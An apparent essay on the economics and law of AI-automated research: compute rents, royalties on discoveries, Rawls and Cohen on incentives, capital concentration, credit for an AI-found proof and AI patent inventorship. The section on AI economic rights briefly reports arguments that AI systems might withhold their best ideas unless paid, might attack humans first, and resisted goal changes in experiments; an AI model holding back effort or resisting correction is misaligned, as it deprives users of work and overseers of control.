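Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Oracle began doing so before them, and 凤凰网 reports that it doesn't expect to return to positive cash flow until 2028. These shortfalls are equally consistent with heavy investment that will pay off later and with investment that is a mistake.

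A finished data centre, like the chip factory in the earlier example, will stay open as long as it covers its running costs. A glut could therefore push prices well below the level needed to repay investors, as in Garicano's second case. But nobody would replace the chips at those prices, and most would wear out within several years. A price near zero can last only as long as the existing chips do, unless new ones also become almost free to make. Garicano's model leaves this out because it takes the amount of compute as given.

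Part of what a data centre owner spends on hardware may be rent to its suppliers. Epoch AI points out that most spending on AI hardware goes on Nvidia's chips, which have a relatively high profit margin. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the data centre owner has to recover the full $40,000. Part of the $30,000 difference repays Nvidia for years of chip design, and part may be rent. Anyone who wanted to tax or share the rents from compute would therefore have to look along the whole supply chain.

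### A share of customers' discoveries

AI companies could try to charge customers for what they discover instead of for the computing time they use. In January 2026 Friar wrote that as AI moved into areas such as drug discovery and energy, licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created". Some readers took this as a claim on users' discoveries. Kevin Weil of OpenAI then said that the company was not doing this and that any future arrangement would be a special agreement with a large organisation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. In February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

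In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) argues that drug companies aren't short of drug candidates. He writes that drugs designed with AI do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. He compares OpenAI's offer to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book.

In the earlier drug example, exclusivity brings in $200 million, development costs $180 million, and AI has cut the cost of discovery to $2 million. A royalty of 1% of the income would repay the $2 million OpenAI spent on discovery. If several rival models could find the same drug, competition would keep the royalty close to 1%. If only OpenAI's model could find it, OpenAI could ask for up to 10%, or $20 million. Any more would leave the drug company too little to pay for development.

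Albergotti's objection would be much weaker if AI could predict which drugs will work. If half of trial programmes succeeded instead of a quarter, development would cost $90 million and there would be up to $110 million to share. His comparison with a word processor fits a model that suggests more molecules, but not one that avoids two failed trial programmes for every drug that reaches patients.

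Under a royalty, both companies would still depend on patents. If every manufacturer could copy the drug as soon as regulators approved it, the drug company would have no monopoly profit to share, and OpenAI would do better to charge for computing time in advance. Royalties could still help a small company that can't afford to pay until a drug succeeds. According to Albergotti, Altman sees the proposal as a way to fund research that needs a lot of capital, and has said that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor in some cases.

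OpenAI's steps since then have been more modest. It lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. In October 2026 it also bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate development. Developing a drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years from choosing a biological target to approval. The purchase takes OpenAI closer to the stage where most of the money goes, but the drug companies still pay for the trials and own the drugs.

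## Large fortunes, incentives and desert

The incentive argument for allowing a $100 billion fortune depends on P6, the premise that the people who receive the returns would otherwise withhold effort, capital or risk-bearing. Effort is usually the most persuasive of these, because founders and engineers often work very hard and might well do less for less money. If machines do most of the research, the argument must rely much more on capital and risk.

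### Rawls and Cohen on incentives

Under the difference principle in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), better prospects for some people are just only if they also improve the prospects of the worst off. Rawls compares people born into the entrepreneurial class with people born into unskilled work. The entrepreneurs' better prospects might encourage them to innovate faster, which would help the unskilled workers too. But Rawls expressly declines to consider how far this is true, so a defender of large fortunes still has to show that these fortunes improve the prospects of the worst off.

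Suppose each founder of a drug company expects to make $10 billion. If they would do less research for $5 billion, and the poorest patients would wait longer for a cure as a result, the larger fortune could be just. If they would do the same research for $5 billion, and the other $5 billion could pay for clinics, the larger fortune is unjust. This distinction is close to the one between quasi-rent and rent, but Rawls's test is harder to pass, because a fortune needed to produce a luxury for the rich would be quasi-rent but might do nothing for the worst off.

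G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, accepts the difference principle but denies that it justifies high pay for talented people. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would produce more at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen doesn't dispute this, but asks how the argument would sound if a talented rich person made it to a poor one. The rich person would be saying that the poor will be worse off under a 60% tax because he or she will choose to work less.

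Cohen compares this with a kidnapper's argument that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The reasoning is valid and the parents may be right to pay, but the kidnapper can't use it as a justification, because the kidnapper made the payment necessary. Cohen grants that withholding labour is very different from holding a hostage, but in both arguments the speaker chooses to make one of the premises true.

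In one example, a doctor could take a hospital post paying £40,000 a year, but £15,000 would cover what the doctor needs to do the job and any special burdens it brings. The other £25,000 could help people who are worse off. On what Cohen calls the lax reading of the difference principle, the extra pay is just if the doctor would otherwise refuse the post. On the strict reading it isn't, because a doctor who sincerely believed in the principle would take the post for £15,000.

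Cohen's argument is about what just people would do, but a finance minister has to set taxes for people as they are. Cohen acknowledges that a government can't bring about the strict version by itself. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still keep high rewards for inventors, just as a parent might agree that kidnapping is wrong and still pay the ransom.

In *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, Lloyd (2025) replies that Cohen misunderstands the purpose of the difference principle, which Rawls describes as a principle of mutual benefit. One of Lloyd's examples is an investor, Nelson, whose taxes are set so that he only just recovers his investment, while any return above that reduces another man's tax bill. The other man gains and Nelson gains nothing, so the arrangement isn't mutually beneficial. On this view, the difference principle may require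 incentives.

This is a good reason for Nelson to receive something above his costs, but it is a weak defence of large fortunes. Nelson would benefit from a profit of 1% or 1,000%, and mutual benefit alone doesn't help us choose between them. Lloyd also argues that Rawls meant the principle to apply to social positions over time, rather than to one person's pay at one moment. On that reading, the principle is less demanding for the doctor, but it could be more demanding for an economy in which some children inherit shares in AI companies and others inherit nothing.

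### When the money goes to capital

Cohen considered only people who produce a lot by using their skill, and expressly set aside the incentive argument for high returns on investment. That argument needs a different answer because capital, unlike skill, can be transferred to someone else. A hospital that wants an operation has to get the surgeon to agree, but a government can transfer shares in a data centre and the chips will run just as fast for the new owner. The owner's willingness to work therefore hardly matters for capital that already exists.

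The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* notes that the difference principle would in practice require equal incomes if differences in pay had no effect on how much people worked. Replacing workers with machines would weaken the case for unequal incomes but not remove it, because somebody would still have to pay for the next data centre, as with the chip factory.

Another of Cohen's examples concerns hospitals but also applies to capital. A public health service might sell better treatment to rich patients and use the fees to improve care for everyone. The poor would benefit, but only because some people were already rich enough to pay. In the same way, a billionaire's investment in a drug trial may help poor patients who would otherwise have no drug. This shows that the investment is useful, but not that society needed a billionaire, since a pension fund with the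 same money could have paid for the same trial.

### Inequality when machines replace labour

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why capital could matter much more in future. In the past, the rich could not keep getting further ahead just by accumulating capital, because machines needed workers. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. As owners bought more equipment, each piece earned less and the workers who used it became more valuable. In developed countries, capital's share of income has stayed between about 20% and 40%.

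If robots and AI can do all the work, this correction disappears. An extra robot is useful even without an extra worker, so almost all income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines. Restrepo reached a similar result for owners of compute, but Trammell and Patel focus more on how ownership is distributed. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

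Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and probably well above 0.9 for share ownership. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini for income would move towards the Gini for ownership.

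Wealth inequality could keep rising, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. Suppose one family starts with 100 times as much as another and earns 12% a year while the other earns 10%. If both reinvest everything, after fifty years the first family has 246 times as much. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to ordinary savers. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

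New entrepreneurs currently interrupt this process by building companies that displace old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing investors own. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives several reasons to doubt a similar prediction. For example, large families divide fortunes, and voters who tolerate billionaires because they think the economy needs them may become much less tolerant once it doesn't.

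Trammell and Patel also give this last reason in their essay. They think democracies would find it easier to redistribute income after full automation, mainly because they would no longer need to reward hard work and entrepreneurship. If they are right, the effort part of P6 fails completely. But full automation is a much bigger change than automated research. A company whose AI systems do all its laboratory planning may still need a founder who can recruit people, raise money and persuade a regulator. For now, automated research weakens the effort claim most for researchers, who were never the main owners of large fortunes.

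The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts the arithmetic but doubts Trammell and Patel's assumption that people will keep control of AI systems far more capable than they are. Zvi also doubts that inequality would matter much if everyone were rich. Someone with $10 million a year would have little reason to complain that somebody else owns a galaxy, unless the owner could turn that wealth into power. Similarly, the egalitarians Cohen describes in the lectures object to hardship at the bottom but have no strong opinion about millionaires and billionaires. Under the difference principle, however, whether the inequality was just would still depend on whether the people with $10 million could have had more.

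### Saving, risk and choosing projects

The strongest case for continued private returns is that growth requires somebody to save. If capital does all the work, the economy grows only as fast as the owners of capital add to it, so a tax that makes them add less slows growth permanently. Trammell and Patel regard this as a serious drawback of the capital taxes they recommend.

A simple model shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose private owners hold $100 billion of capital that earns 20% a year. They save 80% of their after-tax income, and the government gives the tax revenue to the poorest people, who spend it all.

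| Tax on capital income | First-year payment to the poorest | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $17 billion | $287 billion |
| 25% | $5 billion | $48 billion | $465 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $47 billion | $217 billion |

The 50% tax is better for the poorest people for the first 19 years, and the 25% tax is better after that. A Rawlsian could therefore support quite large private fortunes for the sake of poor people who haven't been born yet. But the 5% tax is worse for the poorest than the 25% tax for the whole period, so the argument doesn't favour the lowest possible tax, and it doesn't depend on who owns the capital. A public fund that reinvested the same share of its income would grow at the same speed, provided it could resist pressure to spend more.

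Some taxes discourage saving less. Trammell and Patel explain that in an economy where output is proportional to capital, a flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving at all, because it takes the same share whenever people spend. Such a tax would redistribute consumption but let ownership become ever more concentrated. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should have less effect on how much they save. P6 is weakest for inheritances, because an heir did nothing to create the fortune and the founder may not have been saving for the heir.

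Rewarding risk is a separate argument from rewarding saving, because savers can keep their money in government bonds. Investors in research need a higher return than bonds pay, but not an unlimited one, and OpenAI's past terms for investors are some evidence of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI used to limit investors to at most 100 times their money, with any further profit going to its non-profit arm. Someone who invested $100 million could receive up to $10 billion, so a 1% chance of reaching the limit would have been enough to break even on average. Investors put in billions of dollars on those terms.

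Investors later wanted the cap on their returns removed, and OpenAI removed it when it reorganised in 2025. Investors who can choose between a company with a cap and one without will prefer the one without, even if they would have accepted a cap that applied to both. The removal therefore doesn't prove that the cap had made the research unprofitable.

A tax's design also affects how much risk investors take. Suppose a $100 investment is equally likely to gain $60 or lose $40, so its average profit is $10. A 50% tax on gains alone turns that into an average loss of $5, and nobody invests. If the government also refunds half of any loss, the average profit is $5 and the investor faces half the risk. An investor who wants the original gamble back can invest $200. The economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave made this point in 1944. A government can therefore take a large part of the winners'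 gains without discouraging risk, as long as it shares the losses too, though it is hard to stop people from claiming false losses.

Owners may also move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel point out that this is easier when capital grows quickly, because owners only have to send their new investment elsewhere. If returns are 5% a year, it takes about a decade before the lower-tax country has twice as much of an investor's capital, and if returns are 100%, it takes a year. Capital flight is a good practical reason for governments to coordinate their taxes, but Cohen's reply still applies if it is used as a moral defence of the fortune, because the owners choose to move their money.

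A large stake may still reward good judgement in choosing projects. Trammell and Patel expect differences in judgement to fade as investors come to rely on the same AI advice, although those with private knowledge could earn more for a while. Zvi objects to the idea that robots will work just as hard at any tax rate, because owners and AI systems will decide what the robots work on, and taxes will influence that decision. The objection is fair, but it applies to any rule about who gets the money, including patents, which already steer research towards things that sell.

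### Locke's argument from labour

If incentives can't justify a fortune, its defenders may say that the owner deserves it. They usually draw on John Locke, who argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own their own labour. Someone who gathers acorns from common land has added labour to them, and so comes to own them. Locke attached two conditions: people must leave enough of the same quality for others, and they must not take more than they can use before it spoils.

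The argument seems to suit unpatented ideas better than acorns, because a nonrival idea always leaves enough for others. A patent leaves others with less, because it also stops people who had the same idea independently from using it. Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), concluded that independent inventors should be free to use their inventions and that a patent should last only about as long as it would have taken somebody else to find the invention. Automated research could make that time very short. If two companies give the same problem to similar models and the second would have finished ten weeks after the first, a patent under Nozick's rule would last about ten weeks.

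The philosopher Edwin Hettinger criticised the labour argument on several grounds in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989). Inventors build on the work of earlier people, so their own labour accounts for only part of an invention's value. The market price is a poor measure of that part, because it depends on what other people want and can afford, and on how much competition the law allows. Even an inventor who deserves a reward may not deserve ownership of the invention. Someone who rescues a child from a river, for example, deserves a great deal but does not come to own the child. Hettinger thought that thanks, recognition, wages or public support could be suitable rewards for intellectual work.

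Defenders of Locke answer that critics like Hettinger think of labour too narrowly, as physical effort that adds a measurable amount of economic value. They say Locke meant purposeful work that makes something useful for human life, which includes working out how to make a drug. This is a reasonable defence of a human chemist's claim to own a drug, but it gives less support to someone who only asked an AI system for one.

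Locke thought that people could own the results of work they hadn't done themselves. He treats the grass his horse has eaten and the turf his servant has cut as his property. An AI company could say that its model is like the horse. But then the company's claim depends on owning the model, and we have to ask how it came to own a model that it built partly from other people's writing.

### Who earned a discovery?

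On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all worked throughout, they spent 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody can patent a theorem, so little money is at stake, which makes the question of who deserves the credit easier to see.

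Several groups could truthfully say the proof would not have existed without them. OpenAI's engineers built the models, and its investors paid for the chips. Mathematicians had worked on the equations for generations, and millions of people wrote the text the models trained on. If being necessary to the proof were enough to own it, each group would own the whole proof.

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. If there are four groups and all are necessary, each gets a quarter. Authors whose work was in the training data therefore have as good a claim as the investors if we count them as one group. But if we count each author separately, almost all of them get almost nothing, because removing one author's work would have made no difference to the proof.

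The engineers have a good claim, but it isn't specific to any one discovery. They contributed to everything the model does, much as a teacher contributes to everything a student later discovers, and we don't usually give teachers a share of their students' patents. The engineers also received salaries and often shares. Investors did no labour in Locke's sense, unless going without their money in the meantime counts. They have a better claim because OpenAI promised them a return, and people should keep their promises. That claim protects investments already made, but it doesn't settle what terms society should offer the next investor.

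Earlier scientists perhaps have the strongest claim based on effort, but many are dead, and the living ones published their results for anyone to use. People whose work was used as training data often didn't agree to that use. Paying each of them would be difficult and perhaps pointless, because a fund of $10 billion a year, divided among a billion people, would pay $10 each. A claim that so many people share is a better argument for lower prices or public income than for individual royalties. Senator Bernie Sanders makes a similar appeal to collective knowledge in a bill on public stakes in AI companies.

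A user's claim to a result can range from none to very strong. Someone who only types in a well-known problem has added very little, but someone who supplies unpublished data or the right method may have done the most important part. The Navier–Stokes dispute is about this kind of contribution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

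The mathematician Terence Tao reported on his blog that on November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that the equations can produce infinite speeds even without an outside force. The proof is strong evidence that Buckmaster and Alpöge knew what they were doing, but it isn't evidence about what OpenAI knew in September. The dated instructions the company gave its agents would be much more informative about that.

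OpenAI doesn't have a strong claim to own a result like this one, whether its account or Buckmaster's is right. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' 880,000 hours mattered less than they seem to, because people had already found how to approach the problem. On OpenAI's account, two groups reached the result independently at almost the same time. The first group can then claim credit but, by Nozick's rule, has almost no claim to an exclusive right.

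### Economic rights for AI systems

The agents did the work, but nobody paid them. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this could eventually become an economic problem. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that AI systems with human-level abilities should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Without these rights, they say, AI systems will have little reason to innovate, because their owners will take whatever the systems discover.

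Salib and Goldstein's evidence comes from forced labour. One study they cite found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. Serfs had little reason to work hard or try new methods when somebody else would take the benefit. Salib and Goldstein expect the same to be true of AI systems that have their own goals and could use money to pursue them.

They also argue that unpaid AI systems may end up in the wrong jobs. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic, even if the model would be more useful there. And without wage offers, a system can't compare them to learn where it is most valuable, so one that could make major scientific discoveries might spend its time answering customer complaints. This argument is more convincing than the one about effort because it doesn't require the system to care about money. But companies that rent out AI already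 see what customers will pay, so the problem is mostly limited to work that would help a competitor.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems would use up some of the wealth they earned. They argue that even if AI systems took half of everything, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If economic rights raised growth from 5% to 7% a year, the economy would reach that size in about 37 years. Developers would still have a reason to build AI systems because they could receive a share of the systems' earnings.

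AI systems' share of wealth might grow over time. In Trammell and Patel's model, wealth eventually goes to whoever saves the largest share of their income, and AI systems don't need to spend on food, holidays or retirement. Suppose capital earns 20%, human owners save 80% of their income and AI systems save all of it. AI systems that began with 1% of the world's capital would own half of it after about 136 years. Salib and Goldstein would address this by taxing large concentrations of wealth, whether people or AI systems held them, which assumes that people could still enforce the tax.

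Another argument for these rights has nothing to do with innovation. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would each have reason to attack first. Regular trade would give both sides something to lose, but only if AI systems could make enforceable contracts. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights. Someone could accept this argument and still think that AI systems would invent just as much without pay.

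The main weakness of the case from innovation is that AI systems may not need payment to do good research. Serfs had families to feed and wanted things that their lords hadn't chosen for them, whereas training shapes what an AI system tends to do. The model that found the attack on HAWK did so without any payment. If developers can train a system to pursue good research for its own sake, a wage adds nothing. If the system wants something else badly enough to hold back its best ideas, more training may be cheaper than paying it. Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody yet knows how to train a system so reliably, and cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. Those experiments show that training can leave a model with goals its developers didn't intend, but not that the model would do better research for payment. A laboratory could test this by promising some of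 its agents computing time of their own and comparing their results with those of identical agents promised nothing.

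## Inventions without a human inventor

AI systems can't own patents today, and in most countries they can't count as inventors either. A company normally gets the right to patent an invention from the person who conceived it. If no person conceived it, nobody can patent it, though a company may still be able to keep it secret.

### What the courts have decided

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents, on a "neural flame" and a "fractal container", and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. His lawyer, Ryan Abbott, argues that patents on AI output reward the people who build the machines. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, ruled against Thaler because the patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. Thaler claimed no part in the inventions, so the court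 left open whether inventions that people make together with AI can be patented.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023, and also held that owning DABUS didn't entitle Thaler to patent what it produced. The judges added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Germany's highest civil court accepted a similar approach in 2024, allowing an application that named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

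In *The recognition pathway*, Bahebe and Li (2026) report that the European Patent Office's board of appeal, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court and the Swiss Federal Administrative Court have also insisted on a human inventor. But the Swiss court said in 2025 that a person may count as the inventor if they contribute significantly to the AI's processing of data, recognise the result as an invention and apply for a patent. That test is fairly easy to pass, and Bahebe and Li want a stricter one that requires the person to use expert judgement to pick out the valuable result and then confirm it by experiment.

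American law requires an inventor to conceive the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete invention in their own mind. A general goal or research plan isn't enough. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to ask whether each named person had contributed significantly, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach. An AI system isn't a person, so it can't be a joint inventor. When somebody works alone with one, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, which can supply ideas without becoming inventors.

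Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, point out that the underlying law hasn't changed. They see the revised guidance as a change of emphasis under a new administration, which wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Examiners also presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors. However, courts don't have to follow the guidance, and the comparison between AI and laboratory equipment is awkward because AI, unlike a microscope, can produce a molecule that nobody had thought of.

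### Who invented rentosertib?

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills untreated patients within a few years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that a Phase III trial had begun, and credits its AI platform with discovering and designing the drug. The company has two US patents, one on a family of compounds that includes rentosertib and one on using a similar family of compounds to block a type of protein. Both list only people as inventors, according to *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III. Its Patents Name Only People*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe.

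*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. The company's scientists gave one AI system data from patients' tissue and restricted its search to kinases (a class of signalling protein) that were fairly new to the field and that a small molecule could reach. The system ranked the kinase TNIK first. The scientists then chose which pocket on TNIK the drug should fit, specified a point where it had to form a bond, and favoured molecules that would reach into a cavity behind the pocket. A second system ran 30 generative models to produce structures, some of which the company made and tested. The early ones bound well but dissolved poorly and broke down too quickly in liver tissue. A further round of changes led to rentosertib, about 18 months after the search for a target began.

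Patent lawyers would have to decide whether the people in this story conceived the molecule or only a good plan for finding it. Wang (2025), in *Navigating the USPTO's AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery*, writes that the AI produced a varied set of candidates and that choosing among them took a lot of human expertise. Wang would be expected to give this account as Insilico's general counsel, but older cases give it some support. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the USPTO's appeal board treated the researcher who picked out the active structure from several as its inventor, because nobody had conceived that compound before. But in *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the person who first confirmed that a compound worked was not its inventor, because someone else had already thought of the structure. No court has said whether a structure proposed by AI counts as already thought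 of by someone else.

The likely position in the United States therefore depends on what people contributed:

| What people did | What AI did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Thought of the molecule | Predicted that it would work | Patentable |
| Asked for a drug against a disease | Supplied the molecule | Ownerless |
| Chose the protein and pocket, set limits, selected from the results | Supplied the molecule | Patent granted, but open to challenge |
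| Made an inventive change to the molecule | Supplied the original | Changed version patentable, original doubtful |

The first row resembles the case of AZT. In 1994 the Federal Circuit held that a drug company's scientists had invented the drug's use against HIV, even though they weren't sure it would work and government scientists' tests helped confirm that it did. In the second row, a company could still name the employee who typed the request, and the USPTO would probably believe it, but the patent would be invalid if it emerged that the employee wasn't the inventor. The last row is possible because courts decide inventorship separately for each claim in a patent, so a company may lose its claim to the molecule but keep its claim to a particular version of it. A chemist who worked out an unusual way of making the AI's molecule might also qualify as an inventor. In *Falana v. Kent State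 University* (2012), the Federal Circuit counted a method of making a set of compounds as a contribution to conceiving them.

Rentosertib seems to fall between the third and fourth rows, and a court would want to know who proposed the final changes.

If a patent leaves out an inventor, its owner can usually correct the mistake by adding the missing name. In April 2026, in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because nobody could find the missing inventor, so the owner couldn't correct the mistake. An owner could never add an AI system as an inventor, so if a court decided that an AI had conceived the invention, the patent would probably be invalid.

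A rival has the most reason to bring such a challenge once the drug is selling, after the company has paid for the trials. In the earlier drug example, exclusivity was worth $200 million and costs were $182 million. If the patent failed, the FDA's five years of regulatory exclusivity would still be worth about $88 million. The project is not worth starting if the chance of losing the patent before launch is above about 16%. Doubtful patents may therefore deter trials even if courts eventually uphold most of them.

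### What is obvious to someone with AI

A company with a human inventor can still be refused a patent because the invention was obvious. Examiners consider whether it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field who knows what is public. Something that person might have tried counts as obvious only if they would also have had a reasonable expectation of success.

The imaginary person used to judge obviousness has the tools that are normal in the field. If most medicinal chemists use a model that designs good kinase inhibitors, the imaginary chemist has one too. Suppose an examiner gave that model everything public on the filing date and asked it for a TNIK inhibitor 100 times, and the applicant's molecule was among the top five suggestions in 60 of the runs. It would be hard to argue that the molecule was not obvious. If the model had instead listed it among millions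 of others without ranking it highly, trying it would have had little chance of success. In 2025 researchers designed a new antibiotic by using AI to generate nearly 30 million structures, then making and testing 22 of them. The outcome of an AI-based test of obviousness would depend heavily on how well models rank their own suggestions.

*Creative Destruction for the Patent System?* (Perritt, 2026) considers the extreme case in which AI invents everything and everything is therefore obvious. Where AI does most research, much of the output will by definition be what a capable AI system produces when asked. If the skilled person is assumed to have such a system, the obviousness test could exclude most inventions from patent protection without any change in the statute.

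Rai thinks we are some way from that. Serious research usually combines AI with a company's private data and know-how, and under settled law an examiner can't use secret information to show that an invention was obvious. General-purpose models have improved since Rai wrote, as the attack on HAWK shows, so private information may protect patents less in fields that rely mostly on reasoning. That protection should last longer in biology, where the data come from experiments. The drawback is that a strict obviousness test would deny patents to people who use public models on public data, while a drug company with a million unpublished test results could go on patenting molecules that its own model finds easily.

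Examiners would also have to decide how much compute the skilled person can afford. A molecule that any $50 search would find seems obvious, but one that takes $5 million of searching may not be, even if the same model does both searches. Examiners would also need a model that finished training before the filing date, because a later one might have been trained on the patent application.

If patent offices could solve these problems, they could use the obviousness test to achieve much of what the windfall argument calls for. They would refuse patents on inventions that others would soon have found cheaply, without needing a special category for AI that applicants could avoid. The weakness of this approach is that they would also have to refuse a patent on an obvious drug molecule, even if it still needed $180 million of trials.

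### Blocking patents by publishing everything

In the United States, a publication can block a later patent even if its author never made the thing described and suggested no use for it. Examiners presume that a skilled reader could make it. A patent applicant, however, has to show some use, however slight. Blocking a patent therefore takes less than getting one, and a structure in a long list of chemicals can be enough to block a patent on that chemical.

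AI can generate long lists of possible inventions very cheaply. *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy, 2021) discusses using it to mass-produce prior art, meaning publications that can block later patents. A company might do this to stop rivals from patenting in an area where it wants to work, or it might file thousands of patent applications and publish whatever it doesn't want to own. In 2024 the USPTO asked for comments on whether AI output that no person had reviewed should be presumed to work as described, as prior art usually is.

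Publishing molecules at random would block almost no patents. Rai cites estimates that between 10^33 and 10^60 drug-like molecules are possible. Even at the lower estimate, a list of a trillion would cover only one in 10^21. To block a rival, a publisher has to target proteins the rival cares about and use a model good enough to suggest the same molecules. This would mainly block patents on molecules that are easy to rediscover. Losing those patents does little harm unless the molecules also need expensive tests, which companies may decline to run without a patent.

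### Does a patent still buy disclosure?

Patents can also be defended because they make inventions public, whether or not they encourage research. In return for exclusivity, the owner has to publish a description of the invention. Other people can study the description at once and use the invention freely when the patent expires. Without a patent, the owner might have kept the invention secret indefinitely.

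The value of the patent bargain depends on how long the invention would otherwise have stayed secret. If rivals would have needed ten years to find it themselves, publication lets them learn from it ten years sooner. If AI lets them find it in six months, the public grants up to 20 years of exclusivity in exchange for learning about the invention six months sooner.

Publication also saves rivals the expense of repeating the work, but if the work is cheap, the saving is small. Suppose 50 companies would each have spent $100,000 repeating it, or $5 million in total. In the earlier example of a patent earning $20 million a year, the high price cost society $10 million a year by shutting buyers out, so six months of the patent would do as much harm as all the repeated work.

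That argument depends on rivals knowing what to look for. A company may keep its secret for a long time if it solves a problem nobody else has noticed or finds its answer through private experiments. An ownerless drug molecule is unlikely to stay secret once it is on sale, especially as regulators require a good deal of disclosure, but a better catalyst or chipmaking process could stay inside the factory. Perritt writes that inventors are already relying more on secrecy and head starts, and ownerless manufacturing processes would give them another reason to.

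The disclosure defence is weaker still if the descriptions are poor. Rai examined 135 patents on molecules and similar products from companies that rely heavily on AI for drug discovery, and only four mentioned using AI at all. Most went straight from a biological target to a family of molecules that were supposed to act on it. Companies may fear that disclosing their use of AI would invite challenges over inventorship and obviousness, although older drug patents don't explain much about how the drugs were discovered either. The patents disclose the molecules, which would have been hard to hide anyway, but very little about how to find others. The companies could therefore keep their search methods secret, and in automated research the method may be worth more than any single result.

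AI can also write patent descriptions. According to Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked several AI platforms to describe how to implement unproven technologies. None produced a workable answer, but their descriptions were credible and would often have satisfied examiners. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. The more worrying implication is that examiners could approve descriptions that don't work. AI systems can now read every published patent, so an error in one could mislead many more researchers than before.

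### Four proposals

The simplest proposal is to leave inventions without a human inventor in the public domain. Gabison reaches this conclusion in *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?* after considering the AI's creator, its owner, its user and the machine itself as possible rights holders. Rewarding one of them weakens the incentives of the others. For example, if the creator owned everything a customer discovered, customers would pay less for the machine and put less effort into using it. Gabison expects the parties to make money through contracts and other business models instead.

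A public-domain rule would work well for products that anyone can inspect, and it would stop a company with a lot of compute from using thousands of machine-made patents to keep others out of a field. It would give companies no reason to disclose secret processes, and any company that shared one by contract would still have to keep it secret from everyone else. Large companies would also keep their advantage over small discoverers who have only an idea to sell. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because a company can get a patent by exaggerating an employee's contribution.

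Some patent lawyers propose removing that temptation by letting the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. Congress would replace "individual" in the statute with "inventive entity" and abolish the inventor's oath. No patent could fail because a person had contributed too little. Rai doubts that the Constitution allows Congress to treat machines as inventors. Supporters reply that the Federal Circuit based its decision in *Thaler v. Vidal* only on the statute.

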